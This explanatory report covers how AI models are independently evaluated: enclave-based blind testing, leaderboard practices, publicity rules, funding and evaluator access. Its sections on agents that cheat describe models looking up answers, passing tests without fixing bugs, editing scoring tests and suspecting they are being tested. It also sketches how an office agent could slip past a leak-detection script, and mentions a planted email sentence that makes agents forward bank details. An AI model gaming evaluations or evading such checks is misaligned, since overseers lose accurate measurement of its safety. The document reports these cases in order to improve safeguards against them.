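4. If their programs need to fit together closely, the two sides exchange a fake model and fake prompts to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection, using OpenMined's software PySyft. Either side can black out trade secrets in its code. A tool then checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved calculations, none of which can send data out.
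6. Both sides review the code, and nothing runs until both approve it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen. In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers to their prompts and judged them.

Both evaluations worked. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights. Trask and colleagues don't report how safe the answers were, so their paper is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

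*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial of the idea in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used public material in place of their own secrets.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
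| Cloud provider | Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the test | Google, which owned the model |
| Model's design | Fully visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |

In the 2024 trial, writing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everybody on one call. Transferring the material and running it took 71 seconds of that time. The 2026 pilot had real secrets to protect, and its main bottleneck was again the time people needed to agree on contracts and review code.

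### How blind it was

Isaac and colleagues' technical report is more cautious than their statement that Google "cannot see" the evaluator's prompts. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from public parts would have taken Google too much engineering work, so some of its code went into the enclave without anyone outside Google inspecting it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. In principle, uninspected code could copy prompts out of the enclave, which step 5 is supposed to prevent.

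Google also signed and verified the report containing the software's fingerprint. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because the build uses Google's private signing keys.

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave still requires trust, because it protects users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. Here the cloud provider was the company under test, which makes that condition less reassuring than it would be with a provider that had no stake in the test. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, although the other half come from the organisations on the other side of the test or from OpenMined.

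The pilot was still a big improvement in preventing accidents, because readable prompts never ended up in ordinary logs that somebody might later train on. It gave less protection against deliberate cheating by Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, as in 2024, would remove part of that problem, and an independent reviewer could inspect the hidden code under a confidentiality agreement.

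The procedure also has to work for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one chip, whereas the largest models need many chips that constantly exchange data. Trask and colleagues name this as the next step. The 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model's design, so encrypting them may not be enough.

Computing costs depend heavily on the chip. NVIDIA's H100 graphics chip loses less than 5% of its speed when it runs as an enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an enclave on Amazon's cloud using ordinary processors and paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word). Without an enclave, the price was $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave more than doubled the cost, while using slower, ordinary processors instead of a graphics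 chip raised it more than twentyfold.

Unlike the pilot, Schnabl and colleagues' design has the enclave publish a signed record linking the test result to a fingerprint of the exact model. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can then get proof that it is the one that passed. Without this link, a company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one. The researchers also suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can decide which to trust. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose the weights and the prompts.

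NIST is also interested in the approach. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential (CAISI, 2026).

### What a secret test can't show

A secret test can still fail to measure safety, because secrecy shows at most that nobody had the questions in advance. If a company ran a badly written test in a perfect enclave, the score could be meaningless even though it was precise and confidential.

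Secrecy can make a bad test last longer. Users found errors in the public airline benchmark's answer keys because they could read the tasks and argue about them. A company that fails a private AILuminate prompt for a bad reason will never know which prompt it was. MLCommons invites companies to write in if they disagree with a grade, but they can't cite the prompt as evidence.

AILuminate also shows that a well-guarded test can leave out something important. MLCommons acknowledges that it measures only harmful answers, not usefulness, so a chatbot that refuses every request could get the highest grade. MLCommons considers such a chatbot an outlier, which is probably right, but hiding the prompts does nothing to detect chatbots that refuse too many requests but not all of them.

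An organiser could let a few outsiders with no product in the test read a random sample of the hidden items. If they check 300 items and find no faults, the true share of faulty items is probably below 1%. The organiser could also publish items after retiring them, when they no longer need to be secret, so that readers can judge whether last year's test was any good.

### Tools, web access and set-up

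Agents complicate all these arrangements because their scores depend on more than the model. The tester decides which tools and instructions the agent gets, whether it can use the web and how long it can work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the same model could solve more tasks with a better set-up.

CAISI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. It had been giving agents internet access so that they could install the packages they needed, while other evaluators ran the benchmark offline. CAISI discovered the difference by reading their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which set-up to use. Two evaluators could easily have published different scores for the same agent and wrongly attributed the gap to the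 model.

This makes it harder to decide who should run the test. A developer may give its own agent hints that an ordinary customer wouldn't have, and an organiser may accidentally put some agents at a disadvantage. Sharing a written specification of the tools, time limits and web access before testing helps with both problems, because each side can see what the other is doing.

Enclaves are also awkward for agents. An enclave protects secrets partly by restricting what the software inside can send out, but an agent that books flights or reads websites has to send data out constantly. The office agent would be easier, because its mailbox, files and colleagues are simulated and could all be inside the enclave. If an agent needs the live web, its searches could leak the prompts, even if the agent's developer never looked at them.

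### Agents that cheat on the test

An agent can also find the answers or fool the scorer by itself, even if everyone at the company that built it is honest. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* defines this as solving a task in a way that the evaluator didn't intend, whether or not the agent broke a written rule or could have known better. Leaving the agent's motives out of the definition is sensible, because the score is wrong whatever they are.

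CAISI searched its old test records for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it wouldn't have in real life, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the job.

| Benchmark | What some agents did | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer in an online write-up | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
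| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | Read a later version of the software in which somebody had fixed the bug | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the automatic tests without properly fixing the bug | Five by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench, 15 known security flaws | Had the required effect on the target without using the flaw | Several models, on several tasks |

These numbers are small, but they matter more on a smaller benchmark. Five false passes out of 498 tasks raise a score by one percentage point, which would matter only if the competing scores were close. On a benchmark with 15 tasks, a single false pass adds almost seven points. People checked every success in the table, but CAISI warns that its search could have missed others. The table is a poor basis for deciding which company's models cheat most, both for that reason and because CAISI had run some models more often than others.

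Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. In other failed attempts, models edited the tests that would score their work, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests first. A guess by a stuck agent is fairly harmless, but editing the tests is more worrying because a real company might not restore them.

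All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents are much more capable. NIST (2025) expected that better models might also be better at finding ways to cheat, and cited some evidence for this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had changed benchmark tasks so that nobody could solve them honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

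Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to well-behaved agents. If one agent looks up the answer and another does the work as intended, the first may get the higher score. On a safety benchmark, the evaluator would then be rewarding the kind of behaviour the test is supposed to catch.

The office agent could also get past the script that searches its messages for invented account numbers. If the coordinators leave the script's list of numbers in a shared folder, the agent could find it and remove only those numbers from the spreadsheet. It would then email the employees' home addresses to the accountant and still pass.

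### CAISI's safeguards

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reading transcripts above all. CAISI uses language models to find suspicious transcripts and people to check them, because cheating is too rare for a small random sample to be enough and reading every transcript takes too long.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the system. Each reviewing model gets the transcript, the official score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The model reports any cheating it finds, the messages where the cheating occurred and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI combines the verdicts of several models. Its published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

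Other organisers could follow CAISI in starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see the cases that reviewers miss. They could also give reviewers the intended solution, which made CAISI's much more reliable. Without it, CAISI's reviewers often flagged unusual but honest solutions as cheating.

CAISI also changes the tests themselves:

- It now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, agents can install software and visit a list of approved websites.
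- It recommends deleting files that give away the answer. CAISI had once left a Cybench answer in a settings file, and agents found it.
- It suggests extra checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as testing a repaired program with different numbers.
- It tells agents the rules, and recommends marking a run as failed if the agent breaks them.

Good rules are hard to write. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw. Taken literally, this banned them from downloading the program's source code, which a human expert would routinely do. But the instructions didn't require agents to exploit the flaw, so an agent could take down the server by a cruder method without breaking any rule. The new instructions let agents download the source code and require them to exploit the flaw. They also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

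Each restriction makes the test a little less like real work. An agent that is safe offline may behave differently when it can search the web, and a buyer whose staff will use it online needs to know how it behaves there. Organisers of the office-agent track could give all agents a saved copy of a few hundred web pages, some with planted instructions. The agents could then search, and could still behave unsafely, but they couldn't look up the test answers.

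CAISI also wants evaluators to publish transcripts, which conflicts with keeping the test secret. It suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. Published transcripts let outsiders investigate flaws in a test, which they couldn't do if it were fully private. For example, when users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's history, they could check the published transcripts to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

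For the office-agent track, I would have the coordinators run the agents themselves through ordinary customer accounts, using newly written requests. The developers' servers will still receive those requests in readable form, so the coordinators should assume that every request is at risk after one round. They could reuse 40 of the 80 risky requests the next year and write 40 new ones. With five attempts per request, each agent would have 200 runs on old requests and 200 on new ones. If an agent leaks data in 4 of the old runs and 20 of the new ones, while the other agents do about equally well on both, it has probably been exposed to the old requests. The coordinators should then score it only on the new ones.

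## Controlling how results are published and advertised

Even when a test is well guarded, submitters can mislead people by choosing which scores to advertise. A company that came ninth overall may have come first on one topic and want to advertise only that result. TREC deals with this by requiring every participating organisation, and anyone else who wants access to the results archive, to sign NIST's agreement on disseminating results.

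TRECVID (2011) used the same agreement. One person signs its form on behalf of the whole organisation, including its employees and representatives, so a researcher's signature also binds the marketing staff.

### The seven clauses

1. Scientific papers must be fair and objective, explain that the tasks and procedures are experimental, state the limits of the test and cite the full conference proceedings.
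2. Organisations can't use TREC results in advertisements in newspapers, magazines, journals or other publications.
3. They can't send press releases about the results to media with national or international coverage.
4. They can mention results in marketing literature and local newsletters, but the claims must be accurate, name the measure used and cite the proceedings. If an editor may rewrite the text, the author should try to make sure that the new version still follows the rules.
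5. Websites count as marketing literature and should link to TREC's site.
6. Nobody can compare their system with another named team's on an individual test. Other comparisons between systems need an accepted test of statistical significance, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. Anyone who informally compares a system with a baseline, or with the general level of performance, has to make clear that the comparison is informal.
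7. The program chair must receive a copy of any publication that quotes or refers to the results.

NIST may exclude an organisation from future rounds if it breaks the terms "or spirit" of the agreement.

The clause on websites weakens the clause on press releases, because a company that can't send a national newspaper a press release about its score can still put an accurate claim on its website, where the newspaper's reporters can read it. The last clause relies on companies to report themselves, and they don't need the chair's approval before publishing.

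### Why NIST bans advertising

NIST explains that TREC is not a product test. A valid product test would need more control over the task and how each company runs its system than is compatible with research. Companies also don't have to enter the system they sell, so a low score may not reflect the quality of their products.

The agreement's second reason is that inaccurate or incomplete claims could damage participants' reputations and discourage them from entering again. If a company's failed experiment could appear in a rival's advertisement, the company would probably enter only its safest system, and everyone would learn less from the round.

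The rules limit publicity, but NIST publishes every submitted run in the proceedings and archives it online under the submitter's name, so a group can't remove a run because it dislikes the score. In the 2011 Legal Track, for example, TREC lists 16 runs from the Indian Statistical Institute and nine from the software company OpenText. But NIST deletes the registrations of groups that never submit anything, so a group that looks at its own output and drops out before the deadline leaves no run in the archive.

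### The company that TREC barred

The Legal Track tested software that helps lawyers find the emails and other documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *TREC Study Finds that Technology Assisted Review is More Cost Effective*, ten organisations took part in 2011 and ranked 685,592 documents for each of three requests. OpenText did best on the first request, the University of Waterloo on the second and the software company Recommind on the third, so all three could have advertised a win.

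The track's official overview, which the blog quotes, warns against using the results to claim that one system is generally better than another, or comparing them with results from earlier years. It adds that TREC had barred one participant from future rounds for advertising "such invalid comparisons". Law Technology News, a trade publication, identified the unnamed participant as Recommind. *TREC Document Review Project on Hiatus, Recommind Asked to Withdraw* (Durusau, 2012) quotes a press report in which Recommind confirmed that it had been asked to leave, for sharing results prematurely. Both explanations could be true, since a company can advertise an invalid comparison too early.

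ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012) quotes a good reason to distrust comparisons on this track, which is that teams put in very different amounts of effort. Six teams spent ten hours or less reviewing documents in individual rounds, whereas Recommind spent 150 hours in one round and 500 in another. The organisers wrote that "efficacy must be interpreted in light of effort". A law firm that saw only the scores couldn't tell whether they came from good software or from a lot of human reading.

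The archive also shows that an advertisement could be truthful but selective. Entrants had to estimate how many documents were relevant to each request. In one run listed in TREC's *Legal Track results*, Recommind estimated 2,955 for one request, and the official figure was 3,012. For another request, it estimated 8,112, and the official figure was 1,239. An advertisement could cite 98% accuracy on the first request and omit the second.

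TREC kept Recommind's runs in the archive, so researchers didn't lose any data. The exclusion probably had little effect on the company at first, as the Legal Track didn't run in 2012. TREC cancelled it because there wasn't enough time to prepare the requests and answers for a new set of documents. The agreement is the only editorial control that TREC or the track has over what participants write. Other breaches may have ended with a private warning, which would leave no public record.

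### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies often advertise their positions on public leaderboards. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023 and has since become a company, with $150 million of announced investment. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

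*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let companies test several unreleased models under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 such models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in spring 2025, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The study found none from academic laboratories.

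To see how much luck could matter, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could choose the higher-scoring version would gain 38 points and nine places, though some of that gain might reflect a real difference in quality.

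Private testing also gives a company more data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data from Arena and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related automatic test rose from 23.5% with none to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix.

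They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they started the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to get few votes. Their stake in the rankings is a reason to check the numbers, but much of the data is public and Arena confirmed that it allows private testing.

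The model on the leaderboard can also differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version and promised to update its policies.

### The best of ten

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants of a model. Each has a true score of 70 on some test, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical size of its random error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high:

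1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points

So the company will publish a score of about 73 for a model that deserves 70. The bonus grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Equal variants tested | Average bonus for reporting only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Three points may be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival has a better model, with a true score of 72, and tests it once. The first company will outscore the rival about 24% of the time if it also tests once, but about 68% of the time if it tests ten variants and reports the best.

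It is sensible to pick the variant with the highest score, because real variants usually differ in quality and the score partly reflects that. But the company makes a mistake when it reports the same score it used to pick the model, because that score also includes the luck that helped the model win.

### Arena's reply

Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said larger companies tested more models because they developed more, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also disputed the size of the bonus. Singh and colleagues had simulated a bonus of roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the bonus at about 11 points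 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

By the arithmetic above, Arena's estimate of an 11-point bonus from 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5 points. But the two identical copies' scores had margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of ten equal variants would gain about 17 points. Arena's estimate is plausible for a model with many votes but too low for one with few. The simulation's 100-point gain looks far too high for equally good variants.

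Arena objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores wasn't meaningful. That is correct, but it doesn't help a reader who looks only at the ranks, and a company benefits from publishing the higher of two scores even when the difference is due to chance.

Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total close to Arena's.

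Arena's better argument was that new votes arrive after a model's release. If a company chooses a variant using 1,000 votes and the public then casts another 1,000, the average bonus falls by half. It disappears if Arena discards the original votes. But new votes don't reveal the scores of the variants the company chose not to release. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped this problem. He argued that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company is building useful models.

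### What changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 follows one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy a year later |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Scores of unreleased models go only to the company, which can withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Every company can test several, within Arena's capacity, but the policy gives no number |
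| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire unavailable, outdated or outclassed models, with no quotas |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments that can favour new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list records them all |

Other rules became stricter. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or hold back the score. A company that wants a score shortly before a model's release has to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the entry if the released model turns out to be different.

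Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived. This rule covers more cases than the one Arena promised in its reply, which applied only to companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. But the reply promised 2,000 new votes, and the policy now requires only "enough". Arena has dealt with much of the bias in individual scores, but readers still can't see how many attempts a company needed.

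### The MS MARCO compromise

*MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes the MS MARCO search leaderboards, run mainly by Microsoft researchers, which made every submission public. Anyone could therefore see if a group was submitting again and again in the hope of a lucky score. Each group could make at most two submissions a month, and only one of those could be a minor variation on an earlier system.

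The organisers also checked the document-search leaderboard for overfitting, using 45 queries that didn't count towards the public score. The three institutions with the most submissions had made 12, 11 and 7, but the top-ranked system came from an institution that had made only two. On the uncounted queries, which had the same kind of labels, that system came third or fourth depending on the measure, so it was good but perhaps not the best.

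Craswell and colleagues consider the gold standard to be TREC, where participants make a single submission on new queries each year. They regard old test collections as the worst case, because researchers can try thousands of variations and publish only the best one.

### Why safety results need names

TREC's ban on publicity works for research but would be a bad fit for agent safety, because employers and regulators can't use a result without naming the agent. A ban would also be hard to justify to the people whose data an agent leaks.

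Some government institutes name the agents they test, and others don't. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published their leakage results without naming the three agents. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* names Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Anonymity is reasonable while testers are still working out their methods, as in a pilot, because a faulty score could unfairly hurt a company. Anonymity becomes harder to defend once testers trust their results enough to recommend that people act on them.

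Commercial rankings of agent safety already exist. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 named models across 90,000 real sessions. The index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Companies will presumably advertise a high position, as they do with Arena's other rankings.

TREC's reason for the ban still matters, because named results are fair only if the coordinators control the factors that TREC does not. They need to test the product that customers can buy, record its version and settings, and run every agent under the same conditions. If they can't, they should call the exercise research and keep the ban.

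### Registering and publishing every attempt

A safety campaign could require developers to register their agents. The coordinators would publish each agent's name, version and planned number of runs before sending it the first official request. If a developer withdrew, the entry would stay on the website, marked "withdrawn", whereas TREC would delete it.

They would then publish every official attempt. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe variants of an office agent, each on 400 risky jobs, and the true leak rate is 5%. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average a little over 3%. If the developer publishes only that one, employers will think the agent is much safer than it is. Readers can correct for this when the campaign publishes all ten, because they can add up the results and find roughly 200 leaks in 4,000 jobs.

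Developers can reasonably object that this rule could discourage them from testing early, when problems are easiest to fix. The campaign can let them practise as much as they like on separate requests. It could also offer private tests of unreleased variants, provided that it publishes the number of private tests when the product comes out and gives the released version a new test, with requests that nobody used to choose that version. Developers could advertise only the new score.

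### Fixed wording for claims

Developers will describe a good result as generously as they can, so the campaign should write the sentence for them. For example:

"In the May 2027 office-agent test, version 3.1 of Agent A leaked private data in 14 of 400 risky jobs (3.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 6%) and completed 71% of all jobs safely."

The wording includes the share of jobs completed, so that readers can spot an agent that simply refuses. It also includes the date, because scoring methods change. On 12 October 2026, Arena changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models' scores shifted. The old method used only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit for it. An advertisement from the week before would have quoted a score that Arena no longer endorsed. The campaign should ban words such as "certified"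 and "safe", because no result on 400 jobs can justify them.

TREC's rule on significance tests would work well for agent safety benchmarks, but they should drop its ban on naming rivals. Suppose Agent B leaked data in 20 of its 400 jobs. If the jobs are independent, two equally safe agents would differ by at least as much as Agents A and B did about 30% of the time, so Agent A's maker shouldn't be allowed to advertise its agent as safer. If B had leaked data in 32 jobs, the claim would be fair.

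The campaign also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If twenty agents were all equally safe, a test with a 5% error rate would still produce about nine or ten "significant" differences among their 190 pairs, and developers could look for one in their favour to advertise. The coordinators should therefore correct for the number of comparisons and publish one list of those that developers may advertise.

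### A reply without a veto

Arena's dispute with Singh and colleagues shows why a developer should have the right to reply. Singh and colleagues sent Arena their recommendations before publication but did not need its permission to publish. Arena later published a detailed response, which made useful criticisms of the simulation and gave Arena's own estimate of the bonus.

A safety campaign could send each developer its results two weeks before publication. If the developer shows that the coordinators tested the wrong version, they should correct the mistake or repeat the test. If the developer disagrees with the definition of a leak, the coordinators should print its reply beside the score, with a limit of perhaps 500 words. People with no product in the test would decide which kind of complaint it is, and the publication date would change only if they found a real error. Developers can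 also use the contract that gives testers access to demand control over the report, so the campaign needs to settle this rule before signing.

### Holding back dangerous details

Publishing some details of an attack could help criminals. Suppose the coordinators find that one sentence hidden in an email makes four of the agents forward employees' bank details. Because employers are already using these agents, the coordinators should publish the leak rates on the planned date and describe the attack in general terms. They could send the exact sentence to the affected developers at once and publish it 90 days later.

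A safety campaign that delays publication should fix the end date in advance, as TREC does when it delays the release of participants' papers. Otherwise a developer could block publication indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more time. If an attack still works after 90 days, the coordinators could withhold its exact wording for longer, as long as they publicly name the agents that remain vulnerable.

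### Penalties

TREC's penalty of exclusion would work badly for safety tests. It would deprive the company's customers of information, and a company with a dangerous agent might welcome it. The campaign should keep testing the agent but take away the company's right to advertise the results, which it could do by registering the campaign's name as a trademark and licensing it to developers that follow the rules. It should also publish a correction beside the agent's score, with the misleading claim and the company's name, so that buyers who saw the advertisement can find out what was wrong with it.

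## Paying the evaluator and granting access

A campaign struggles to enforce its rules against a developer it depends on. Suppose the maker of the best-selling office agent pays half of a campaign's labelling bill and supplies the accounts that the coordinators use for testing. The coordinators find that the company's agent leaks private data in 8% of risky jobs. Even if the company makes no threats, they know that next year's round depends on its goodwill, so they may recheck an 8% result more carefully than a 1% result, or agree to another delay.

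### Who pays for the older campaigns

TREC's sponsors, NIST and the US Department of Defense, don't sell search engines, so neither gains when one entrant beats another. But public budgets are unreliable. NIST no longer promises to label every track, and in its call for 2027 it doesn't ask proposers where the replacement money would come from. A university grant would be harmless, but a company could pay for the labels in a track it also enters. NIST could deal with this by adding a ninth question to its form, about who would fund the labels. WMT already takes money from companies that enter its test, though it names them.

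CLEF gets money from many small contributors. In 2013 it set up a non-profit association to keep the campaign going, and Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues say that the community's financial contributions support the association. No single contributor has much power over such an association, but it is unlikely to have much money. CLEF's 2025 conference had a record 254 participants. If each gave the association €50 (an invented figure), it would have €12,700, enough for about 320 hours of labelling at €40 an hour, and lab organisers would still need money from elsewhere.

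The protein-prediction contest CASP depended for years on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which doesn't enter the competition. In the summer of 2025, Science magazine reported that the grant money was running out. CASP still held its 2026 round, and anyone who relies on the results has good reason to ask who paid for it. The organisations that can most easily afford to fund CASP include companies that make protein predictors, such as Google DeepMind. CASP hides names from its assessors, so a gift from an entrant wouldn't necessarily affect the scores, but it could affect which categories the organisers run.

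### What OpenAI could see in FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about a funder's access concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch AI added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the work.

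Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, which became widely known in January 2025 after a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and answers, except the answers to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3.

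Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company can benefit from the answers without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, lower than in OpenAI's own test in December. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model and may have let it use more computing power. If an independent funder had paid for the benchmark, readers would have had much less reason to wonder whether OpenAI had misused the answers.

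Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with its contributors, and promised to tell future ones about funding and access from the start. It also disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see. These were the right changes, because mathematicians need to know who will get the answers when they decide whether to contribute.

The 50 held-back answers are a limited safeguard because they would reveal that a developer had trained heavily on the other 250, but not that it had gained a few points from them. Suppose a model solves 90 of the 250 problems whose answers its developer has (36%) and 13 of the other 50 (26%). Even if the developer had never used the answers, luck alone would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in six.

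### Six proposals and four questions

Readers of any outside test need to know who selected the evaluator, who paid, what access the evaluator had and who could edit the report. Six recent proposals for testing AI systems differ widely on these points, partly because of who wrote them.

Companies whose systems are under test wrote two of the six. One is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, which described its members' practices in August 2025. The other is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

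Evaluators helped write two more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies. None of its authors lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation, but several work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including AVERI, Apollo Research and METR. More than 100 people, including the heads of several evaluation groups, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

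The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the government network that ran the joint tests of agents, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a pooled fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They were fellows at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and at SaferAI, which works on measuring it.

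| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who can edit the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer, which also decides when and how deeply to involve it | No rule in the summary | Depends on the purpose of the test | No rule in the summary |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Undecided, but they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Increases over four levels | The company can correct facts, and the public version can have redactions |
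| OpenAI | No rule | No rule | Includes records of the model's reasoning where the test needs them | No rule |
| Government network | Not a topic | Not a topic, beyond controlling costs | Not a main topic | Not a topic |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The company, which should choose several independent organisations | Anyone, if payment doesn't depend on the findings | Like that of highly privileged employees | The evaluator, after time-limited redaction |
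| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Companies pay the fund, which pays the evaluator | "Sufficient", through secure systems | No rule |

The government network's document is a manual for running automatic tests, so it understandably does not cover contracts. It also leaves most questions about agents to other guides. The lack of guidance on contracts matters more in OpenAI's playbook, because OpenAI describes it as being about "independent, trusted" evaluations. Even when a test is technically excellent, the company may have chosen and paid the evaluator and edited its work.

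The playbook is useful on technique. OpenAI says that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the successes and found that the model had cheated on some of them. Without those, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The playbook also contains good evidence that access to a model's reasoning can change an evaluator's conclusion. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test, compared with none in a version without the incentive. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this and been too confident about how the model behaves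 when it doesn't suspect a test.

Money for computing matters for the same reason. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised an agent's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the larger budget. A developer that pays for the computing can therefore make a dangerous agent look weaker by setting a low limit, without changing the report. The evaluator needs to control the computing budget, whoever pays for it.

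### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how far readers can rely on it. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks | Several versions of a model, its reasoning and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and actual practice |
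| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some of the system's internal workings, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
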